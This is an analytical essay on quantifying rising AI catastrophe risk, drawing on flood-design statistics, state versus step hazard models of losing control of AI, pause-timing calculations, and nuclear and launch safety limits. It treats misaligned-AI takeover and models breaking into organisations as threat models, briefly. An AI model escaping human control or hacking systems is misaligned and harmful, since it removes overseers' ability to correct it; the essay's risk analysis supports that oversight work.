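Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, objected that the average wait no longer gives much information about how waits are distributed, and that it depends on what happens after the structure is out of use. On the quadrupling trajectory, for example, the expected wait is 4.8 years if the growth continues indefinitely and about 18 years if it stops after year three, although the risk in the first three years is identical. Another definition sets the 100-year level so that the expected number of exceedances in the next 100 years is one. Rootzén and Katz pointed out that this always leaves a chance of about 63% that at least one occurs, which is far too high if the result is a catastrophe.

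They propose stating a period and a probability together. The design life level is the level that has a given chance of being exceeded at least once while the structure is in use. They illustrate it with an imaginary dike, where both the typical yearly maximum water level and its variability grow by 0.2% of their starting value each year. The "2015–2064 5% highest water level" is 11.5 metres, so a dike of that height has a 1 in 20 chance of flooding at least once in those 50 years.

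| Method for the imaginary dike | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% level for 2015–2064, with the trend | 11.5 m |
| 5% level for 50 years, if the 2015 climate continued | 10.9 m |
| 5% level for 2065–2114, with the trend | 12.6 m |
| Expected wait for a flood above 11.5 m, trend continues | 251 years |
| The same, trend stops in 2064 | 788 years |

The value in the third row is higher than in the first, although both periods last 50 years. An engineer therefore has to know which years a dike will serve as well as how many.

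Rootzén and Katz also describe a variant that caps the risk in the worst single year. For the dike, 12.0 metres is the lowest level that the water has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in any year to 2064. They recommend plotting the yearly risk as well, because it can change a lot within one period. In an example using temperature records from Fort Collins, Colorado, the chance that the temperature stays above 24°F all winter is negligible in 2021 and 2.1% in 2100.

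The same idea applies to an exceedance curve, with deaths in place of water level. Suppose the quadrupling trajectory describes events that kill 1,000 or more people, and that events become ten times as rare with each tenfold increase in deaths. The cumulative hazard of events with N or more deaths over the three years is then 0.0454 × 1,000/N. The death toll with a 0.1% chance of being reached in that time is about 45,000. An analyst who held the initial rate constant would get 3,000.

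The comparison with a dike is imperfect, because nobody can build AI to withstand a given number of deaths. And although a closed model has something like a design life, from its release until the developer switches it off, open weights have no end date, so the analyst has to choose a period for them and accept that some of the hazard falls outside it.

### The case for keeping the stationary model

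Several hydrologists thought that abandoning stationarity would make flood estimates worse. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, defined a stationary process as one whose statistics stay the same, even if the process changes all the time, as a river does. If a river's average flow wanders unpredictably, the right model is a stationary one with a wider spread but no trend. For example, if yearly flow varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 units, and the average varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

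They argue that a non-stationary model needs a deterministic reason for the change, one that gives the statistics as a known function of time. Their example of acceptable evidence is a record of how much of a river basin has become urban. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) turn this into a simple test of whether anyone can predict the change in deterministic terms.

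Their practical objection is that adding a trend to a model can make its estimates worse. A static model is biased if the hazard is rising. A model with a trend has less bias, but more parameters to estimate from the same data, so its results vary more. If the trend comes from an unreliable projection, both the bias and the variance can increase, and the community pays for a dike of the wrong height.

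Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reached a similar conclusion after reworking published analyses of three American rivers with the uncertainties included. A non-stationary model assumes that its trend will hold for the whole life of the structure being designed. If the modeller found that trend only by fitting curves to the data, the choice of curve adds another source of error, and the wrong choice can easily give physically inconsistent results. Serinaldi and Kilsby advised engineers who have only a fitted trend to keep a stationary model and assess its uncertainty properly.

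Supporters of non-stationary models had conceded part of this. Rootzén and Katz warned that a linear and a quadratic trend may look almost the same in the records but diverge in the future. They estimated a 5% chance that the heaviest daily winter rainfall in Manjimup, Western Australia, between 2011 and 2060 would exceed 121 millimetres. The standard error of that rainfall level was 36 millimetres, which doesn't include the possibility that the form of the trend was wrong.

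Milly and colleagues answered that missing a real trend is an error too. The effect of climate change may still be too small to detect in noisy river records, but it is growing, and a dam built now will stand for decades. They agreed that projections are uncertain but did not think this made them worthless. They also noted that their critics had suggested allowing for more uncertainty in the future than in the past, which is itself a departure from stationarity. They did not claim to have found a replacement for the stationary model, and practice has been slow to change. A British review, *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, found that estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges still relied on stationarity. Only average sea level was routinely treated as changing.

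### How far the reply holds for AI

Including a trend improves a forecast if the analyst's estimate of the growth rate is typically off by less than the growth rate itself. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard grows by g a year, and the analyst's estimate of g is typically off by s. After T years, a static forecast of the logarithm is off by g × T because it ignores growth, while a forecast with the trend is off by about s × T. Both forecasts also carry any error in the estimate of today's hazard.

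Floods often fail this test. In the formula for the imaginary dike, the yearly chance of water above 11.5 metres grows only about 1.7-fold between 2015 and 2064, or roughly 1% a year. An engineer would need to know the growth to within about one percentage point a year, which is hard with a few decades of records. If the hazard from AI quadruples yearly, the test is far easier to pass. An estimate that usually falls between no growth and 16-fold growth a year would do as well as the static model, and anything more precise would beat it.

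But the test assumes that the growth is real. If the hazard is constant, any estimated trend only adds error. The evidence that *capability* is growing is strong. Developers announce new models and evaluators measure them, which provides something close to the deterministic knowledge that Montanari and Koutsoyiannis ask for. There is no comparable evidence of growth in deaths. Applying the growth rate of a benchmark to the frequency of disasters is what Serinaldi and Kilsby warned against. The case for a trend is stronger in hacking, where models have already broken into real organisations, than in laboratory biology.

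The critics' alternative, holding the hazard constant, is also weaker for AI than for rivers. A stationary flood model is based on decades of measurements. As Jackson and colleagues note, modellers can check estimates of flood risk against flood records, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Holding the AI hazard constant therefore means extending this year's expert guess into later years. That may still be reasonable for a few months, but over several years it is a forecast of no growth and needs as much justification as any other forecast.

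One way to avoid choosing is to use several models at once. Jackson and colleagues favour this approach and point to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Here is the three-year probability of a disaster for four growth rates, all starting at 0.001 a year:

| Yearly change in the hazard | Three-year probability |
|---|---|
| Halves, because safeguards outpace capability | 0.13% |
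| None | 0.30% |
| Doubles | 1.0% |
| Quadruples | 4.4% |

With equal weights, the average is 1.5%, and three-quarters of it comes from the last row. The average depends heavily on the weights, and nobody can yet set them by past accuracy as weather forecasters do. The table is more useful without the average, because it shows that the disagreement about growth changes the estimate by a factor of more than 30. Models with such different estimates may still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which Jackson and colleagues think may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

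Rootzén and Katz recommend planning from the start for later changes to a structure and for regular updates of its risk figures. A dated AI curve is easier to update if the analyst publishes the forecast chance of each capability level separately from the risk at that level. Anyone can then score the capability forecasts within a year or two, as models arrive or fail to arrive, and replace them without asking experts about epidemics again. A figure of 1.02% published on its own can't be corrected this way, because readers can't tell whether it came from a 60% chance of a 1.5% risk or an 80% chance of a 1.2% risk.

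## Risk from running a model and risk from building the next one

A risk curve indexed by date adds up risk by the month or year. This suits the risk from AI models already in use, which continues for as long as people run them. The risk from building a more capable model depends instead on how much capability developers add, and may be the same whether they take one year or three.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have been the first to name this distinction, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, so it grows with the time spent there. A step risk comes from moving to a new state and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Asteroids are a state risk, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats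 the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step risk. The total risk would jump soon afterwards and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent later ones.

Bostrom was comparing states of the whole world. For risk curves, state hazard is the danger that accrues for each month that AI of a given capability operates, and step hazard is the danger that accrues for each unit of capability gained.

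### Why faster progress can mean less risk

It may seem obvious that slower progress is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that for state risk the opposite can be true. They consider catastrophes that end civilisation, and first suppose that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then the same whether one adds it up over time or over technology levels:

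∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1 / speed of progress) dA

The factor 1/speed is the time spent per unit of technology. Suppose civilisation has to cross a dangerous stretch, with a hazard of 0.01 a year, before it reaches safety. If the crossing takes 20 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18%. At twice the speed, these fall to 0.1 and 9.5%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the hazard would continue forever and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

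Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two limits to this result. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. The result also requires all technologies to speed up together, including those that make people safer. In their counterexample, the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where the denominator represents safety measures that improve with time no matter how fast other technology advances. The cumulative hazard over all time is 2 if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5 but infinite if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, so acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

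One model of step risk treats progress as a series of dangerous experiments. If the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others run at the same time, running them sooner changes the date of a possible catastrophe but not its probability. Stopping before the most dangerous experiments would lower the total risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety, so growth can lower the hazard indirectly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of their paper, concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. But this applies to technology as a whole, and it doesn't show whether AI companies should speed up while safety research continues at its own pace.

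### One equation for both hazards

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the two hazards into one equation for AI:

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- λ(t) is the hazard rate per month of a catastrophe, which here means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.
- F is capability. It runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
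- h(F) is the state hazard, per month, of operating AI of capability F.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. Multiplying it by dF/dt, the speed of progress, turns it into a rate per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and making them pursue the intended goals. The factor e^(−S) lowers both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

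At the end of Gan's illustrative scenario, for example, h is 2.82 a month, k is 8.07 per unit, capability grows by 0.349 units a month, and S is 1.55. The hazard rate is therefore (2.82 + 8.07 × 0.349) × e^(−1.55) = 5.64 × 0.212 = 1.20 a month.

The equation covers a single kind of catastrophe and doesn't specify a death toll, so it can't produce an F-N curve. Producing one would require a separate h and k for each number of deaths.

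### What slower progress does

Suppose a company's current model has a state hazard of 0.002 a month. The next model has a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and building it carries a step hazard of 0.10. The company runs each model for either six or twelve months. Safety research either achieves nothing or halves all the hazards every six months. These numbers are invented.

| Time on each model | Safety research | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
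|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Achieves nothing | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.232 |
| 12 months | Achieves nothing | 0.264 | 0.100 | 0.364 |
| 6 months | Halves hazard every 6 months | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.102 |
| 12 months | Halves hazard every 6 months | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.070 |

Going half as fast doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged if safety knowledge stays the same. If safety research works, going slower lowers both, because the company takes the step with better methods and each later month of operation is safer. In this example, the reduction in monthly risk outweighs the risk added by the extra months.

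Gan's model is more favourable to delay than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model because safety knowledge grows with time even when capability stands still, much as the denominator does in their counterexample. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety research can make progress without stronger models to study. Gan tests this by varying the assumptions about research. If safety knowledge is equally easy to gain at every capability level and never goes out of date, the best time for a 12-month pause is the beginning of the scenario. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time is month 9.2.

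### A scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe

Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. In that example, going from F = 0 to F = 1 at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Since 1 − e^(−H) = 0.75, the cumulative hazard H is ln 4, or 1.386. Gan assumes that three-quarters of this hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which AI crosses in roughly the last three months.

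| Period | Cumulative hazard | Average per month | Probability, if no catastrophe yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 months | 0.35 | 0.023 | 29% |
| Last 3 months | 1.04 | 0.35 | 65% |
| All 18 months | 1.39 | 0.077 | 75% |

The average for the whole period, 0.077 a month, is over three times the average for the first 15 months and less than a quarter of the average for the last three. A single yearly figure would also be misleading. By Gan's formulas, the probability of catastrophe is about 15% in the first twelve months, but 74% in the last twelve for a world that has survived the first six months.

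The hazard rate rises about 255-fold during the scenario, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. Most of the increase comes from the speed of progress, which rises 28-fold, while the hazard per unit of capability gained rises only ninefold. If the scenario were right, the hazard would therefore be much steadier per unit of capability than per month, though not constant.

These inputs are judgments and assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose the concentration of hazard near the end and the equal split between state and step hazard. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's view that outside risk assessments and a government limit would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this cut as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that each month of safety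 research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The length of the scenario is also very uncertain, because the AI Futures Project's own forecasts have medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### When delay raises the total

A month's pause has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is m × A, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month and A is the cumulative hazard still ahead. The cost is w, the state hazard of running the current model for another month. If the company afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, a pause raises the total risk when

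m × A < w

At the start of the scenario, a pause would avoid hazard at a rate of m × A = 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 a month and add it at a rate of w = 0.002 a month, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 17, A has fallen to 0.66 and w has risen to 0.18, so a pause would avoid 0.057 a month and add 0.18. Pausing stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety work during the pause, m is larger and that point comes at month 16.7.

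If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and waiting only increases exposure to risk. Gan finds that in that case, permanently cutting the computing power for capability research enough to stretch the 18 months to 30 would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A temporary pause can reduce risk even without any safety progress, because computing power keeps growing during it. After a 12-month pause at the start, the company would have four times as much computing power as before and would get through the most dangerous capability levels faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster finish subtracts 0.201, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A 12-month pause that starts at month 12.8 or later would raise that probability.

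That last result holds only if step hazard is proportional to speed. If the step hazard per month instead grew with the square of the speed, going twice as fast would mean four times the monthly hazard for half as long, doubling the total hazard per unit of capability. Gan warns that catching up quickly after a pause could then add risk.

### How much depends on the assumptions

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same equation to study three companies racing for commercial leadership. The table shows the effect of changing state hazard's share of the total hazard. Each row keeps the 75% probability at full speed and the 40% probability after the 12-month pause. The middle column is calculated from Gan's formulas, and the last column gives Gan's results if all three companies agree to slow down by the amount that is best for them jointly.

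| Share of full-speed hazard that is state hazard | Month after which a pause raises risk | Probability of catastrophe with the joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.6 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 15.9 | 5.8% |
| 75% | 15.3 | 7.0% |

More state hazard makes waiting riskier, so the balance tips earlier and the joint slowdown leaves more risk. The differences are small because most of the waiting happens while the models are still fairly safe. But if state hazard made up more than about 79% of the total, the model would no longer fit Gan's assumption that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research.

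Gan also tries a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the Samotsvety forecasting group gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The cumulative hazard is then 0.288. With the same timing, the hazard averages 0.0048 a month in the first 15 months and 0.072 in the last three, each about a fifth of the earlier figure. Under the joint slowdown, the probability of catastrophe is 3.8%. An extra month of slower development reduces cumulative hazard by 0.017 instead of 0.083. But the balance still tips at month 15.9 if safety research is equally productive, because A and w shrink by the same factor.

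The level of risk depends heavily on the assumed total of 75%, but a better estimate of that total would do little to determine when to pause. That depends on how the hazard is spread over time and how well safety research works.

### Why an annual curve misdescribes step hazard

An annual total can include both hazards:

yearly hazard = months each model runs × its state hazard per month + step hazard of each upgrade made that year

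The yearly total is correct, but limiting it is a poor way to control step hazard. Suppose that each new generation of models carries a step hazard of 0.02, safety knowledge stays the same, and the limit is 0.02 a year. A company that builds four generations in one year reaches four times the limit, while a company that builds one a year for four years stays within it, even though both take on a total step hazard of 0.08. A limit per generation would treat the two companies the same, but state hazard would still need a separate monthly limit.

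We can test this on three decisions, using the earlier example of a current and a next model. Safety research halves every hazard every six months unless stated otherwise.

**A pause.** Pausing lowers the hazard for the year even if it only postpones the danger, since the company may still build the next model afterwards. With working safety research, the annual hazard is 0.102 if the company builds the next model after six months and 0.013 if it pauses for the whole year. If safety research achieved nothing, the figures would be 0.232 and 0.024, a similar proportional drop. A limit of 0.03 per generation would distinguish the two cases. With working safety research, the step hazard falls from 0.10 to 0.03 after 10.4 months, and the company could then proceed, but without it the step hazard would never fall to the limit.

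Suppose the company plans to build and release its next model in January, after six months of safety work, but rushes and does both in December. This raises the step hazard by 12%, from 0.050 to 0.056. Annual figures obscure the increase, because the old year's figure rises by the whole 0.056 and the new year's falls by 0.050. A figure for each model generation shows the 12%. That figure has to cover training and testing as well as release, because in Gan's account the step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A limit that applied only from release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

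A company can get around a limit on step hazard per generation by splitting a large upgrade into smaller ones. An upgrade with a step hazard of 0.05 fails the limit of 0.03. If the company splits it into two equal upgrades and makes one straight after the other, each has a step hazard of 0.025 and passes, although the total is unchanged. A limit per unit of capability would close this loophole. If the full upgrade raises F by 0.2, the step hazard is 0.25 per unit whether or not the company splits it.

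Splitting the upgrade does help if the company waits between the halves. After a three-month wait, the second half has a step hazard of only 0.018. Running the intermediate model during the wait adds 0.013 if its state hazard is 0.01 a month before safety work. The total for the three months is 0.055, compared with 0.075 if the company had made the large upgrade at once and run the stronger model from the start.

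Small steps might also be safer in themselves, if a big jump brings disproportionately more surprises. Gan's equation leaves this out. If the step hazard grew with the square of the jump, two half-size upgrades would together carry half the hazard of one large upgrade, even without a wait between them. It would then make sense for a limit per generation to favour small steps.

A limit per unit of capability also requires a scale on which equal distances mean roughly equal changes in danger. Gan's F is a position between two milestones, and no existing test measures it. The Epoch Capabilities Index would be a poor substitute, since it rose only slightly when hacking ability jumped between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A limit per generation needs no such scale, but a regulator would have to define a generation. For example, OpenAI could reasonably call GPT-6.2 Astra either a new generation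 or an update.

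## Comparing a changing risk with a fixed industrial limit

A criterion line sets one maximum yearly frequency for each death toll, but the yearly frequency of a changing hazard depends on the period an analyst chooses. The same hazard can be above the line for some periods and below it for others.

### One trajectory, several verdicts

In the earlier example, a disaster's rate starts at 0.001 a year and quadruples every year. Suppose a regulator allows 0.01 a year for events of that size. This hypothetical limit is lenient, since HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is fifty times lower.

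| Reading | Frequency per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rate today | 0.001 | Passes |
| Average over year one | 0.0022 | Passes |
| Average over year two | 0.0087 | Passes |
| Average over year three | 0.0346 | Fails |
| Average over all three years | 0.015 | Fails |
| Rate at the end of year three | 0.064 | Fails |

All six numbers are correct, and the last is 64 times the first. The rate reaches the limit when 0.001 × 4^t = 0.01, so t = ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years. The average rate for year two is below the limit, although the rate exceeds the limit for the last four months of that year.

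The date on which the hazard first fails also depends on the averaging period:

| What the regulator compares with the limit | First failure |
|---|---|
| Average over the next 12 months | Month 13 |
| Rate at that moment | Month 20 |
| Average over the past 12 months | Month 25 |
| Average since the start | Month 31 |

The hazard grows eightfold between the first and last of these dates. For a site with a constant hazard, all four methods would give the same verdict on every date.

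Uncertainty about the height of the curve makes the crossing date uncertain too. A tenfold error in the starting rate moves the crossing by 1.66 years. If an analyst's 90% interval for the starting rate runs from 0.0001 to 0.01, errors in either direction are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the growth rate is known, then the hazard has a 5% chance of already being above the limit, a 50% chance of being above it after 20 months, and a 95% chance after 40 months. Reporting these three probabilities is more honest than reporting only a pass or a fail.

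### Matching the reading to the decision

The right period is usually the length of time a decision commits people. A developer that can switch off a closed model within minutes can compare the current rate with the limit and check again the next day. Because the rate doubles every six months, a regulator that needs six months to put new safeguards in place has to start when the rate is half the limit, after about 14 months.

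Yearly averages suit decisions that come up once a year, such as renewing a licence or pricing an insurance policy. A regulator who grants one-year licences would approve year two and refuse year three. Some people would object that the risk is above the limit for four months of year two. If the regulator wants the risk never to exceed the limit, the peak is the right figure to compare with it, much as Rootzén and Katz capped the flood risk in a dike's worst single year.

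An irreversible decision should be judged by the cumulative hazard over the whole period it affects. Suppose the trajectory describes openly released weights that attackers keep finding new uses for. Nobody can withdraw the weights before year three, so the release should be judged by the three-year average of 0.015, which exceeds the limit even though the risk in year one is within it. That average still leaves out any risk in year four.

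Averages over past months are useful for checking whether a company kept its promises, but they are a poor guide to what it should do next because risk keeps rising on this trajectory.

### One model, one company or the world

A frequency also needs a unit of exposure, meaning the thing whose accidents the analyst is counting. HSE's limit applies to one industrial activity. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, uses several units. Its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), sets one limit for the risk of death to any individual, another for radiation doses from accidents at a single facility, and a third for accidents that kill 100 or more people, counted across a whole site. The frequency of these large accidents should not exceed 10⁻⁵ a year, even if the operator adds a second reactor to the site.

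AI has no obvious equivalent of a site. If the limit applies to each model, a company can raise its total allowance by releasing more models. If it applies to each company, the total risk grows with the number of companies. Ten companies, each exactly at a limit of 0.01 disasters a year, would together produce 0.1 a year. A limit for the whole world avoids both problems, but then no company can tell from its own risk estimate whether it is complying.

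Most published estimates cover the whole world. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an epidemic anywhere, and Righetti counted potential attackers everywhere. To compare such an estimate with a limit for one company, an analyst has to divide it among companies, which may not be possible even in principle. Suppose an attacker needs one company's model for planning and another's for laboratory advice. Withdrawing either model would prevent the attack, so each is responsible for all of the risk, and their shares add up to 200%. If either model alone would be enough, withdrawing only one prevents nothing, and each developer can truthfully say that its model makes no difference.

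### Stretching the British line to 100,000 deaths

The biology surveys asked about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. If HSE's point at 50 deaths is extended with a slope of −1, the line is F = 0.01/N, and the allowed frequency at 100,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in ten million years. The experts' median estimates are far above it:

| Condition | Yearly risk | Multiple of the extended line |
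|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 40,000 |

Much of the 150,000-fold gap in this table comes from comparing the whole world with one site. If 30,000 chemical sites could each cause an accident this large, and each was exactly at the extended limit, their combined risk would be 0.3% a year. The baseline also includes human-caused epidemics in which AI plays no part, and most of the experts did not expect the dangerous capabilities until the 2030s. The baseline therefore roughly describes the world before AI could help anyone make a virus. That world already exceeds the limit, so the gap does not show that AI is 150,000 times too dangerous.

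The scope of the estimates doesn't explain the whole gap, however. The virology result adds 1.2 percentage points to the baseline. Here is that addition divided equally among different numbers of developers or models:

| Units sharing the added risk | Yearly risk of each | Multiple of the extended line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 120,000 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 0.012% | 1,200 |

The risk would have to be split equally among 120,000 contributors to bring each one down to the line, but only a small number of companies build the most capable models. If the experts are even roughly right, the risk per company is therefore far above the extended line, and the company is also the wrong unit for the comparison.

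The bigger problem is extending the limit from HSE's point at 50 deaths to 100,000 deaths, which is 2,000 times as many. Over that distance, the result depends mostly on the assumed slope. With a slope of −2, the allowed frequency would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or once in 20 billion years, and the baseline would be 60 million times too high. HSE didn't choose either slope for this purpose, and it warned that its criteria may not be valid for very different types of risk.

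A limit this strict also can't help anyone choose between options. In the first table, the safeguards and screening remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, but the risk still exceeds the limit. Risktec says that criteria must be workable and lose their usefulness if they are too severe or too relaxed.

A regulator can set a separate limit for larger accidents, as ONR did, instead of assuming a slope and extending a line made for something else. ONR counts eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, both on and off the site, because radiation can cause deaths far away and many years later. Its limit of 10⁻⁵ a year for 100 or more deaths is ten times stricter than HSE's point extended with a slope of −1, and five times stricter than with a slope of −2.

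### When a nuclear plant is riskier for a while

Other industries have long had to judge hazards that rise for a short time. Reactors run with a backup pump under repair, and decommissioning an old building can mean breaking open the structure that contains the radioactive material. An AI developer could face a similar question. Suppose a company wants to run a new model for four weeks before its safeguards are ready. During those weeks, the hazard of a disaster is 0.1 a year, and for the rest of the year it is 0.001. The total for the year is

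0.1 × 4/52 + 0.001 × 48/52 = 0.0086

which passes the invented limit of 0.01, although the hazard is ten times the limit for four weeks.

ONR would not accept that calculation as a sufficient defence. Its draft principles allow periods of raised risk, even when the annualised risk would exceed the usual yearly levels, but the operator must assess and justify them. The justification can't rest only on the short duration, on numerical estimates, or on averaging the risk over a longer period. Under the draft, operators also shouldn't focus on changing how often they do something just to lower the annualised figure.

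The operator has to show that it has suitable controls, including ways to reverse the situation if something goes wrong, and that it is monitoring the plant closely enough to tell whether its assumptions still hold. ONR suggests that this monitoring may include a live risk model. It also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who keep extending the period because the work isn't finished. In the AI example, one extra week would raise the year's total to 0.0105, changing the result from a pass to a fail.

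Reversal is probably the most important of these conditions for the AI company. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, it can shut the model down on the second day if monitoring shows misuse. Once it has published the weights, it can't shut down other people's copies, so for ONR's purposes the raised risk would have no definite end.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance for inspectors from October 2025, separates three situations. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the standard to which British operators must reduce risk.)

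| Situation | What ONR expects | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary rise during normal life, such as maintenance | Monitoring, and a quick return to lower risk if the risk becomes unacceptable | A model running while its safeguards are under repair |
| Old plant near the end of its life | A short remaining life with a fixed end, and risk below the unacceptable level | An old closed model with a firm retirement date |
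| Decommissioning that raises risk now to lower it later | A comparison with the risk of doing nothing and with other options | Giving defenders early access to a strong hacking model |

The AI equivalents in the last column are illustrations. In the second situation, ONR may accept that an upgrade isn't worth making if the end of the plant's life is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, a condition that open weights could not meet.

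The third situation resembles the argument that civilisation should move quickly through a dangerous period of technological development to reach safety. ONR's approach would not rule that argument out, but it would require whoever made it to compare the options, including slower ones, and show that they had kept the rise in risk as small and as short as possible.

### American limits on temporary configurations

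The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does put a number on short periods of raised risk. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, covers changes to how long a reactor may keep running with safety equipment out of service. The measure is the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

added probability = increase in the yearly rate of core damage × duration in years

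For a single outage, the NRC considers an added probability of core damage below 10⁻⁶ small. If a broken pump raises the rate of core damage by 10⁻⁴ a year, the plant could run for 0.01 years, or 3.7 days, before reaching that limit. If the increase were 10⁻³ a year, it could run for about nine hours. The limit for a large early release of radioactivity is ten times lower.

A plant's operator can also ask for a one-time extension. The NRC may accept an added core damage probability of up to 10⁻⁵ if the operator takes effective measures to reduce the extra risk. The guide explains that its usual guidelines, which concern a plant's yearly rate of core damage, can't be applied directly because a one-time change doesn't permanently alter that rate. The NRC had run into the problem this section describes, that a yearly frequency is the wrong measure for a hazard that lasts three days. These figures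 come from the guide's first revision, and a notice in the Federal Register (2021) announced a second.

Permanent changes must meet both kinds of limit, because the rules generally don't restrict how often a plant may enter the temporary state. Ten outages a year that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ would pass individually, but together would add 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The ratio between the NRC's single-outage and yearly limits gives a rough idea of what a similar rule would mean for AI. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American reactor operators must keep the frequency of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The limit for a single outage is 1% of that, or 10⁻⁶. Applying the same ratio to the invented AI limit of 0.01 a year gives a limit of 0.0001 for a single run. Although the company's plan meets the yearly limit, its four-week run adds 0.099 × 4/52 = 0.0076, which is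 76 times the limit for a single run. The company could run the model for about nine hours, or for just under four days if it qualified for the tenfold allowance.

The NRC also requires operators to consider outages together when they overlap. This would matter for AI because safeguards often back each other up. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests, and DNA screening independently stops 90% of the attackers who get through. Then 1% of attempts succeed. If one safeguard fails, 10% succeed, and if both fail, all succeed. An analyst who assessed the failures separately would find an increase of 9 percentage points for each and might expect 18 for both, but the true increase is 99.

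Shutting down a reactor has risks of its own, and the guide also allows an operator to compare these with the risk of continuing. An AI company could similarly argue that withdrawing a model would leave defenders without a tool they need to repair their systems. However, the NRC warns operators not to use a large risk from one option to excuse relaxing a requirement. If all the options are dangerous, operators should first look for ways to make them safer.

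### A limit for each launch

The US rules for commercial launches use yet another unit, setting risk limits per launch. According to eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, as of August 2026, an operator may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 10⁻⁴ and the probability of a casualty for any one member of the public is at most 10⁻⁶. These limits are for casualties rather than deaths, so they don't belong on an F-N diagram. For a launch into orbit, they cover the period from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit, so the risk from those few minutes doesn't have to be converted into a yearly rate.

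A limit of this kind suits step hazard, because a developer would have to meet it for every training run or release, however long it took. It would also be extremely strict. If the four-week AI run risks an event that kills 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.0077 × 1,000 = 7.7, about 77,000 times the launch limit. To comply, the developer would have to reduce the probability of the event to 1 in 10 million for the whole run.

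The launch criteria limit the risk of each launch but not the total risk per year. A hundred launches, each exactly at the limit, would together have 0.01 expected casualties, and a thousand would have 0.1. A regulator worried about rapid AI releases would therefore need a second limit on total risk.

Two other parts of the launch rules may be more useful for AI than the numbers. The first concerns failures with severe consequences. An operator has three ways to protect against them:

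1. It can use flight abort, which means ending the flight if the vehicle goes outside set limits.
2. It can show that any reasonably foreseeable failure in any significant period of flight would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties.
3. It can show that the vehicle has enough demonstrated reliability.

The second option does not take the probability of failure into account, so a low probability can't compensate for a terrible outcome. It also applies to each significant period of flight, so the operator can't average a dangerous minute with several safe ones. A model that could help cause an epidemic would never qualify under this option. Its developer would instead need either a dependable way to shut the model down or a long record of safe operation, which a new model does not have.

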